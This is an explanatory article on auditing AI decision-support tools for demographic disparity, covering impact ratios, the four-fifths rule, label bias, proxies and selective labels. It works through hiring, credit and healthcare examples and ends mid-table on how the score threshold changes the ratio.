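# Bias audits of AI decision support: testing recommendations for demographic disparity in hiring, credit and other regulated decisions

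## What a bias audit of a decision system compares

A bias audit checks whether a decision system favors some groups of people over others. The auditor groups the people in a record of the system's decisions by a trait such as sex or race, then compares how often each group got the favorable result. Most audited systems are decision support systems, which score, rank or recommend people while a human or an organization formally decides. Employers use them to sort résumés, lenders to judge who will repay, insurers to price policies, hospitals to pick out patients for treatment, and public agencies to review benefit claims. In these regulated settings, the law limits the grounds on which an organization may turn people away or treat them worse.

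### From personal data to a recommendation

Take a bank that wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has the applicant's income and credit history, and it has a file of past loans, each with a recorded label: repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm fits a model to the patterns in that file, and the model gives each new applicant a score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, describe the most natural score as the probability of the outcome given what the bank can observe:

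r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here X stands for the applicant's data, and Y equals 1 if the applicant repays. If 80 of every 100 past borrowers with the same data repaid, the score is 0.80. Real files rarely hold 100 borrowers with identical data, so the model estimates the figure from similar people. A score can also be much cruder, as in the chapter's example of using body mass index (weight divided by height squared) to measure diabetes risk. The index tends to be too high for tall people, so its errors affect one group more than another.

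Someone has to set a threshold before a score can be used to make a decision. If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting an applicant are equally bad, the best threshold is 1/2, which produces the fewest errors. For a lender, the costs of the two errors usually differ. Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* describes a hypothetical bank that makes $300 on a successful loan and loses $700 on a default. Lending to someone who repays with probability p earns the bank an average of 300p − 700(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p is above 0.7. The bank therefore rejects an applicant with a score of 0.65, even though that applicant will probably repay.

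Some thresholds have less justification. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) discusses a National Comprehensive Cancer Network guideline that recommends annual surveillance for patients with a predicted probability below 0.017 and preventive treatment for those above it. The paper reports finding no rationale in the documentation for this figure, or for using the same figure for patients of different ages and states of health.

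The cutoff matters as much to an auditor as the scores. If many women and few men score just below it, lowering it slightly lets in many more women than men, which changes the comparison between the groups even though nobody's score has changed. Scores can also differ between models with similar overall performance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of selective college admissions, compared two such models and found that they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. An audit of one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version.

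Decision-support software can give the person deciding several kinds of output. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out the city's required audits of hiring tools, covers scores, tags on a résumé, recommendations to interview, and rankings. Software can also support a decision without recommending anything. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models a system that selects a few facts from an application and shows a manager only those. Because the manager can depart from the software's output, an auditor has to specify whether the audit covers the software's recommendation or the human's choice. New York's rule requires an audit of a résumé screener even if the employer uses it only at an early stage and people make the final hiring decision.

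### Groups, rates and two kinds of discrimination

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. In hiring, women and men are both protected groups because the law forbids discrimination based on sex. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration, Part 2* (2025) lists the protected traits in American employment law as race, color, sex, religion, national origin, age, disability, genetic history and military service. Other statutes have somewhat different lists.

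The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favorable outcome. In the New York rule's example, 100 Hispanic women apply for a job and 40 get an interview, so their selection rate is 40%. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model is predicting, according to the labels used. If 90 of 100 past borrowers in a group repaid, the group's base rate of repayment is 90%, regardless of how many members the bank now approves. Much of the argument over bias audits is about whether a gap in base rates justifies a gap in selection rates.

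American law has two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer says he doesn't like women in the workplace and will hire a man. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without adequate justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, a rule that is neutral on its face but excludes far more women than men. Comparing selection rates helps mainly with disparate impact, since an employer could reject one woman out of hostility and barely change the rates.

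### A worked example: 1,000 applicants

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the employer's model recommends 300 of the men and 160 of the women for interview.

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 160 | 40% | 0.80 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. To match the men's rate, women would have needed 200 recommendations, 40 more than they got.

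The ratio is exactly 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted for hiring in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity in selection rates that is large enough, and unlikely enough to be chance, to require justification. A ratio above 0.8 generally does not. The rule's wording does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.8. If the model had recommended 159 women instead of 160, the ratio would have been 0.795, below the threshold.

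### Who does the audit, and from what records

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) sort auditors by their relation to the organization under audit. Internal auditors are part of the organization. External auditors are independent, but the organization hires them, and a contract typically sets the scope of their work. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists or nonprofits, have no such tie. New York requires an independent auditor, and its rule excludes anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Canada's directive on automated decisions relies more on self-assessment. By Cen and Alur's count, federal institutions answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation for their own systems. They also have testing and monitoring duties.

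An "independent" auditor may also only review tests that the company ran itself. In the audit described in the *Harver SSP Public Summary*, which covers a hiring tool, the company carried out the bias testing. The auditor's job was to check the company's methods against a set of criteria and to obtain reasonable assurance that its statements contained no material misstatement, a role similar to that of an accountant auditing a balance sheet.

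Audits can be retrospective, examining decisions a system has already made, or prospective, testing the system before release or on hypothetical cases. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a prospective test for AI agents built on language models, gives the agent invented profiles whose names signal a demographic group. The paper describes the test as a screen to run before deployment, and uses the term "compliance audit" only for impact ratios computed on an organization's real applicants, borrowers or patients.

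A retrospective audit requires each person's demographic group and the decision made about them. The decision is usually in the system's logs, but the group may not be recorded, since some employers never collect it. The federal guidelines call on employers to keep records of selection by sex and by race or ethnic group. Employers with many applicants may keep these records for a sample, provided the sample is large enough and appropriate to the applicant population.

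Some measures need a third fact, the later outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid or the new hire did well. This is harder to get, and it usually doesn't exist for people who were turned down. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Neither an accuracy test nor a verdict

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the outcome. A model can be highly accurate and still useless. The textbook chapter gives the example of a model that predicts no fatal traffic accident for anyone in the coming year, which will nearly always be right but can't identify who is at risk. The more important problem for a bias audit is that accuracy pools everyone together, so it can be high when the gap between groups is large and low when there is no gap.

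The impact ratio doesn't measure how accurately a model identifies good candidates. Suppose the employer's records rated 50% of the men and 40% of the women among the 1,000 applicants as good prospects, and the model reproduced every label. The model would be 100% accurate against those labels, which may not be reliable, and the women's impact ratio would still be 0.80. If the employer instead picked 460 of the applicants by lottery, the impact ratio would be close to 1, but the employer would have learned nothing about who could do the job.

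A low ratio does not amount to a legal finding of discrimination. The Congressional Research Service explains that there is no liability "based solely on a showing of a statistical disparity". The person suing must identify the practice that causes the gap, and the employer can then defend that practice. For example, an employer with a height requirement for stockroom jobs might show that workers need to reach the top shelves, but applicants could still win by showing that step stools would serve as well.

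According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's audit law requires no particular action on a bad result, though other antidiscrimination laws still apply. The department enforces the audit requirement but sends discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The auditor in the Harver summary declined to decide whether the audit law covered the tool at all.

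The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's reading of disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines, is unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission was close to rescinding the guidelines. These developments don't affect how an impact ratio is calculated, but they could change who is held responsible for a low one.

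### What a ratio of 0.80 leaves open

The gap may be due to chance. If ten men and ten women had applied and the model had recommended five men and four women, the ratio would also have been 0.80, but a single decision would have separated the groups. A gap across 1,000 people is harder to attribute to chance, though measuring how much harder requires a separate calculation. Under the federal guidelines, a large difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

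If the gap is real, it may or may not be justified, and the selection rates look the same either way. The model might be weighing a skill that the job requires and that more of the male applicants happened to have, or something like the six-foot rule.

The data may also be incomplete. An example audit in New York's rule excludes 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, and excluding a group that size can change the result. Suppose 50 more women had applied to the employer above without stating their sex. If the model recommended 30 of them, the women's true ratio would be 0.84, and if it recommended 10, it would be 0.76. An auditor using only the labeled records would report 0.80 in both cases.

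Finally, the impact ratio may be the wrong thing to measure. A commenter in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based solely on impact ratios equates bias with any difference between groups. An auditor who accepts this objection would also need data on later outcomes, to check whether the model passed over capable women more often than capable men, or whether the women it recommended performed as well as the men. These measures can give different results from the impact ratio, and from each other, on the same 1,000 applicants.

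## How past discrimination reaches a model's recommendation and the final decision

A model can match an employer's records perfectly and still turn away qualified women. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the worked example come from the employer's own files, where managers have already rated them. Of these applicants, 300 of the 600 men and 200 of the 400 women can actually do the job, a base rate of 50% in both groups. The managers judged the men correctly but rated one in five of the qualified women as unqualified, so the records show only 160 qualified women. A model that reproduces those records exactly recommends 300 men and 160 women.

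| | Men, by the records | Women, by the records | Men, in truth | Women, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 300 | 160 | 300 | 200 |
| Qualified and recommended | 300 | 160 | 300 | 160 |
| Share of qualified people recommended | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified people recommended | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who has only the records will find no errors in either group, because the 40 women the model missed count as correct rejections. The auditor can still see the gap in selection rates, but it would look the same if only 160 of the women really were qualified.

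### Labels that record someone's judgment

This problem is called label bias. The recorded label differs from the truth more often, or in a worse direction, for one group. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on applying fairness methods to working systems, points out that many popular fairness metrics treat the labels in the test data as true. Papers on these metrics often mention that the labels might be biased, but they rarely measure the bias. Measuring it requires another source of truth. For instance, the employer might have new assessors re-rate a random sample of the files with the names removed.

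*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models the kind of label bias in the example, with a prejudiced hiring manager as one of its illustrations. The only label errors are negative labels given to some qualified members of a group. The harm depends on the threshold and on what the model can infer about each applicant.

The model in the table matched every label, so something in the files must separate the 40 misjudged women from the other 160, perhaps a career break that the managers disliked. Suppose instead that the managers' mistakes were random. If the model can't distinguish men from women, it gives all 500 qualified applicants the same score, which is 460/500 = 0.92 because 460 of them have a positive label. If it can, the qualified men score 1.00 and the qualified women 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, both models recommend all 500 people, so the wrong labels don't affect the recommendations.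 With a threshold of 0.9, the first model still recommends everyone, but the second recommends no women. The paper describes a similar tipping point. Once most of a group's qualified members have negative labels, the model that best fits the biased data rejects all of them.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London built a program to copy its staff's judgments. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, a staff member, Franglen, developed it to save work in choosing applicants to interview, and the school hoped it would also make the choices more consistent. The program followed a careful analysis of how staff chose, and by 1979, after adjustments, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname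 and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record.

Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex, and as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview solely because of this discrimination. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 is equal to roughly an eighth of the number interviewed. The school accepted the findings and revised its procedures, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament.

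The program took on the panel's bias by matching its decisions closely, which must have looked like a success. The editorial stressed that the program added no new bias. It also reported that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so a comparison between schools would have made St George's look good. Such percentages mean little without the makeup of the applicant pool, which nobody recorded at the time.

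### A target that stands in for something else

A label can be recorded accurately and still be the wrong thing to predict. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined it using records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the coming year, which the hospital took as a sign of how much care the patient needed.

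The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, the score that put patients into the program automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. The paper attributes this to barriers such as transport and work demands, to lower trust in the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately therefore underestimates how sick Black patients are.

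To measure the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit of selection rates would have missed this. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. The four-fifths rule would have flagged white patients as the disadvantaged group. In the hiring example, the gap appears in the selection rates but not in the error rates. Here the selection rates are misleading, and an auditor can find the problem only by comparing the algorithm's selections with patients' actual health.

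Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The three models were about equally good at finding patients who turned out to be costly or sick, so an ordinary accuracy check would have given little reason to prefer one. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health cut Black patients' excess illness at a given score by 84%.

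### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

A proxy is a variable that reveals something about a protected trait without naming it, such as a surname, attendance at a women's college or a set of purchases. Proxies conveyed information about race in the hospital algorithm, which wasn't given patients' race, and at St George's, where the application form didn't ask for it. Several weak proxies together can identify a person's group almost as well as asking directly.

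Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the combined effect of proxies and bad labels. They took seven datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and medical images, changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, and left the test data alone. They then measured the gap between groups in the share of actual positives the model identified. With one label in five flipped, the same share as in the hiring example, the gap between men and women in an income dataset rose from 8 percentage points to 21. In a set of chest X-rays, it rose from 1 point to 9. Between racial groups in an employment dataset, it stayed at 5 points.

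The strength of the proxies explains much of the difference. For each dataset, the researchers trained a second model to predict the protected trait from the other data and scored it from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). It scored 0.93 on the income data and nearly 1.00 on the X-rays, but only 0.68 on the employment data. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies one by one, the flipped labels did less harm. This fits the arithmetic above, in which random mistakes hurt women only if the model could identify them as women. The test labels came from the original datasets and may have been biased themselves, so the figures measure only the harm from the labels the researchers flipped.

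A hiring tool that Amazon later abandoned used proxies for gender. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five unnamed people, describes a team that began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models were trained on résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men, and rated candidates from one to five stars. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the models to ignore some of these terms but couldn't be sure that other terms wouldn't also put women at a disadvantage.

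The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Dastin doesn't report selection rates or what outcome the models predicted, so a reader can't separate the effect of biased labels from that of having few women in the data. The models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, which contributed to the shutdown. People familiar with the project said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's output.

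### Outcomes that exist only for the people chosen

The employer could train the model on job performance instead of its managers' ratings. But it knows the performance only of the people it hired, just as a bank sees repayment only from borrowers it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the employer hired all 460 people the model recommended, all of them would do well, but the performance records would not include the 40 qualified women it turned away. A firm that trains a model on its current employees, as the assessment vendor pymetrics did for its clients, also lacks performance data on the people it rejected.

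Selective labels distort audits as well as models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests of credit models on approved applicants misrepresented accuracy and fairness across all applicants. Similarly, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that in bail decisions, accuracy figures based on people judges released may be too high if many of those kept in jail would not have reoffended. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies one remedy, which uses another model to predict the missing outcomes. That model has to learn from people who were accepted, so its predictions are reliable only if rejected people with similar data would have had the same outcomes. The paper leaves out demographic parity because that measure doesn't require outcomes.

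It seems obvious that biased decisions in the past will produce a model biased in the same direction. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that under some conditions the opposite happens. Their main model concerns police searches, where an officer searches a pedestrian if

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

Suppose a police officer searches pedestrians when the chance of finding contraband seems high enough to justify a search. The officer estimates that chance from what they record and what they notice but don't record. An officer biased against African Americans searches them on weaker suspicion, and the greater the bias, the smaller the share of those searches that finds anything. A model trained on the search results then gives African Americans lower risk scores than it would if the officer had been fair.

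In hiring, too, managers' bias against women can become an advantage for women in a model's scores. In a simple example, male and female applicants have identical résumés, and the interview sorts each sex into three equally common types, with a 90%, 60% or 30% chance of doing the job well. Biased managers hire men of the top two types but only women of the top type, so 75% of the men they hire succeed and 90% of the women do. A model trained on these results using résumé and sex, but not the interview, will score women at 0.90 and men at 0.75, although the true average for applicants of either sex is 0.60.

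This result depends on how the employer builds its data. If the employer trains the model to predict the managers' decisions, as St George's in effect did, or counts everyone it didn't hire as a failure, the model inherits the managers' bias. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome is measured without bias, which is unlikely to be true of a performance rating from the same managers. So an auditor who knows that past managers were prejudiced still can't say which group the model favors without finding out what the label was and whose records were in the training data.

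### Small groups and later rounds of training

Models also have less data to learn from when a group is small. If a bank's files cover 20,000 long-term residents and 50 recent immigrants, the model will mostly learn what predicts repayment for the residents. A short credit history may be a warning sign for someone who has lived in the country for decades but mean very little for someone who arrived last year, and 50 examples may be too few for the model to learn the difference.

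Ceccon and colleagues found less support than they expected for the idea that a fair model mainly needs more data on small groups. When they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data, the gap in true positives didn't grow by a statistically significant amount in six of eight comparisons. The exceptions were sex in the income data, where the gap rose from 8 points to 21, and sex in the X-rays, where it rose from 1 to 6. When one in five of the group's positive labels was wrong, leaving the group out often made the gap slightly smaller, although most of those differences could have been due to chance. The patterns in these datasets may have been similar across groups, so the result doesn't rule out problems for the immigrants in the bank's files. It does suggest that collecting more records with bad labels is a poor way to reduce the gap.

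Once a model is in use, its recommendations can end up in the training data for the next one. Suppose the employer gets a second batch of 1,000 applicants just like the first, and the model recommends 160 of the 200 qualified women. If the employer trains a new model on those recommendations, it also recommends 160, and the gap stays the same. But if managers review the recommendations and again reject one in five of the qualified women they see, they approve only 128. The next model, trained on their decisions, recommends 128, and the managers approve about 102 of those. The number of men stays at 300, so the women's impact ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.64 and then to 0.51.

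Selective labels make such a loop hard to break, because an employer that never hires the women its model rejects never learns which of them would have done well. Hiring a few rejected applicants at random would provide that evidence but would also lead to some bad hires. Police data has a related weakness. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects where the police were already looking. Patrols sent to those places will then record more crime there.

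### How language models pick up associations

A large language model can bring bias into hiring even if the employer has no records of its own. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. If men's names appear near the word "engineer" more often than women's names do, the model learns that pattern because it helps with prediction, even if no one has labeled anybody as qualified. Developers then tune the model on example answers and on ratings of its output, many of them from people, and the raters' prejudices can enter in much the same way as the managers' did. An employer that tunes the model further on its own past hires adds any bias in those decisions.

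As a result, the model has absorbed a great many proxies. Removing the applicant's name still leaves colleges, clubs and turns of phrase. Tests of finished models have found racial preferences in résumé ranking, but a test of the output can't show which texts or stage of training produced them, so the source is harder to fix than a bad column in an employer's spreadsheet.

### Whether reviewers correct the advice or copy it

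In most hiring, a person looks at the recommendation before anyone is turned down, and many rules on AI rely on that person to catch bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested whether people do so, using 528 online participants. Each participant saw a job description and five résumés: two from white men, two from equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one from a plainly unsuitable candidate. They had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose more people from one racial group than from the other.

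The first round came with no advice. In the later rounds participants saw recommendations that the researchers had constructed, some neutral, some moderately biased and some completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. For high-status jobs, participants chose a white majority at these rates:

| Advice shown | Chose a white majority |
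|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoring white candidates | 75% |
| Recommending only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoring non-white candidates | 25% |
| Recommending only non-white candidates | 9% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from it. When the advice was completely one-sided, they resisted it a little. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the advice favored only non-white candidates. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task seemed to shift choices by about 13% toward candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

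The design made it easy to copy the advice. The four serious candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow it without choosing a weaker candidate, and most had little or no experience of hiring. A European Commission experiment addressed this inexperience by recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that these professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission unit, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but that reviewers' own prejudices still influenced their decisions.

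Evidence from working systems is more mixed. In the hospital study, doctors saw the scores before deciding whom to enroll, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The paper concludes that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference between their choices and random selection is small enough to be chance.

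*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes one experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and several studies in which they often overrode such advice. Some judges did better than the algorithm. But a reviewer who ignores a biased tool may introduce their own bias. The review reports a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the defendant's race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

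Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could look through a list of recommended candidates before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs, or skip the list and search on their own. Lists that recruiters made alone were fairer to women and men than the algorithm's lists, and recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people produced the fairest lists. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly according to how hard the job looked, so some of the difference may come from the jobs. The study follows candidates only until recruiters contact them, because Jobindex doesn't know who got hired.

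Two features of Jobindex may explain why its recruiters did better than the online participants in the University of Washington experiment. The system hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters had less information that could prompt prejudice. They could also add people the algorithm had left out. In the hiring example, a manager who reviews only the 160 women on the model's list can reject some of them but can't add the 40 it missed. To find those 40, the manager would have to go through the files of all 240 women the model rejected.

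## Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule

An auditor who distrusts the managers' ratings in the hiring example can still compare selection rates. Demographic parity is the condition that these rates are equal for every pair of groups:

P(selected | group a) = P(selected | group b)

Each side of the formula is a group's selection rate. It doesn't include whether anyone was qualified, so an auditor needs only each person's group and the decision. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks use parity. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also describes parity as suitable when flawed or biased measurement makes the labels untrustworthy.

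Auditors measure how far a system is from parity by subtracting one rate from the other or dividing one by the other. In the worked example, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 0.80. To reach parity with the same 460 recommendations, the model would have to recommend 46% of each group, or 276 men and 184 women.

Under parity, knowing that the model recommended someone doesn't help you guess that person's sex. Women would make up 40% of the people recommended, the same as their share of applicants, instead of the present 35%. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, count this as a merit because it neutralizes proxies. Parity removes the gap whether it came from surnames, colleges or career breaks.

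### Comparing people who are alike in a legitimate factor

Employers often answer that a gap has an innocent explanation, such as experience. Conditional demographic parity allows for this by comparing only people who are alike in some legitimate factor L:

P(selected | group a, L = l) = P(selected | group b, L = l)

Everything then depends on the choice of L. Suppose the employer's files show whether each applicant has an unbroken work record and whether they passed a skills test. The same 460 recommendations could break down like this:

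| Applicants compared | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 of 600 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Unbroken work record | 252 of 360 (70%) | 112 of 160 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Broken work record | 48 of 240 (20%) | 48 of 240 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Passed the skills test | 270 of 300 (90%) | 144 of 240 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Failed the skills test | 30 of 300 (10%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 1.00 |

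An auditor who conditions on the work record finds no disparity, but conditioning on the skills test shows a disparity larger than the overall figure among the people who seem best suited to the job. The work record justifies the gap only if the job really requires someone who has never taken a career break. If the managers simply disliked career breaks, conditioning on them prevents the audit from detecting how that dislike hurt the women.

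Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how an overall comparison can wrongly flag a gap as bias when it comes from a task-relevant feature such as education, and how it can miss a model that consistently ranks women below men with identical qualifications. Opposite biases can also cancel out, as when a model favors women on one feature, penalizes them on another, and recommends both sexes at the same rate.

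### Where the 80% line came from

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that job requirements that disqualify Black applicants "at a substantially higher rate" are illegal unless they relate to the job. The Court didn't say what counts as substantial. The American Psychological Association's division of industrial psychologists (Division 14) complained about this in a brief in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Federal and state agencies had supplied the only guidance. The narrowest gap that a federal appeals court had accepted as substantial was 1½ to 1, or an impact ratio of 0.67.

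California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals in 1971, and the state included the 80% test in its guidelines of October 1972. By the end of 1976, federal agencies had two competing sets of guidelines. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 replaced them with one set that included California's test.

The agencies made only modest claims for the four-fifths rule. The preamble to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* presents it as a practical device for directing enforcement toward serious discrepancies. *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (EEOC, 1979) adds that the rule is "not intended as a legal definition" and doesn't mean that the government tolerates 20% discrimination. It also explains that the agencies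 didn't rely mainly on tests of statistical significance because these often fail to confirm a large real difference in a small sample.

In an example from the 1979 answers, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The three impact ratios relative to white applicants are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the agencies find an indication of adverse impact only for American Indians. The agencies therefore treated a ratio of exactly 0.8 as passing, although the rule's wording doesn't address it. The figures for women in the worked example wouldn't, on their own, trigger the rule.

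*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists turned the rule into a slightly different metric, popular under the name "disparate impact". This metric reports a violation when the ratio is 0.8 *or less*, so it would count against the same employer. It also divides by the majority group's rate instead of the highest rate. The results therefore differ when the majority has the lower selection rate, as white patients did in the hospital study. Dividing by their rate gives a ratio of about 1.6 and no warning, while the federal method gives about 0.6.

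The metric also can compare only two groups. If the three minority groups in the agencies' example had equal numbers of applicants, merging them would give a hiring rate of 48% and a ratio of 0.80, which would hide the separate result for American Indians. Watkins and colleagues conclude that the metric is irrelevant to a legal finding of disparate impact, and add that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule.

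Even the result of the original rule depends heavily on who applies. Suppose a recruiting drive brings in 100 more women, and the model recommends 30 of them. More women get interviews, but their selection rate falls to 190 out of 500, or 38%, and the ratio drops to 0.76. If the employer's reputation had instead put off 100 of the women whom the model would have rejected, the women's rate would be 160 out of 300, or 53%, higher than the men's. The 1978 preamble warns about both situations and against applying the rule automatically.

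The agencies also look at the whole hiring process before its parts. If the employer interviews the 460 people on the model's list and hires 60 men and 40 women, it has hired 10% of each group's applicants, so the final ratio is 1.00. The agencies would usually not examine the model, even though its ratio is 0.80. A woman the model rejected could still bring a claim.

### The same gap, different ratios

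Ratios give odd results when very few or nearly all applicants are selected. The table shows four pairs of selection rates and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher in each pair.

| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 99% and 98% | 1 point | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 96% and 90% | 6 points | 0.94 | 0.40 |
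| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With 10,000 applicants in each group, the first two rows both show a shortfall of 100 people. In the first row, members of the worse-off group are half as likely to be chosen, while in the second they are twice as likely to be turned down. I don't think either ratio is the correct one in general.

The ratio of selection rates is closer to what applicants care about when a benefit is scarce, such as a place at a selective college. For a rare penalty, such as a fraud investigation, the ratio of people penalized is more informative.

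The third row is the agencies' own example, a ban on hiring anyone with an arrest record. They assume that the ban would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths, but the 1979 answers treat the ban as having an adverse impact because Hispanic applicants are 2½ times as likely to be disqualified and the national sample is large. In the worked example, however, comparing rejection rates would let an employer pass after narrowly failing on selection rates. If 159 women were recommended instead of 160, the selection ratio would be 0.795, but the rejection ratio would still be 0.83.

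Moving the threshold changes the ratio too, even if every applicant keeps the same score. Suppose the model's scores are spread like this:

| Minimum score | Men recommended | Women recommended | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 5 points | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 300 (50%) | 160 (40%) | 10 points | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 540 (90%) | 340 (85%) | 5 points | 0.94 |

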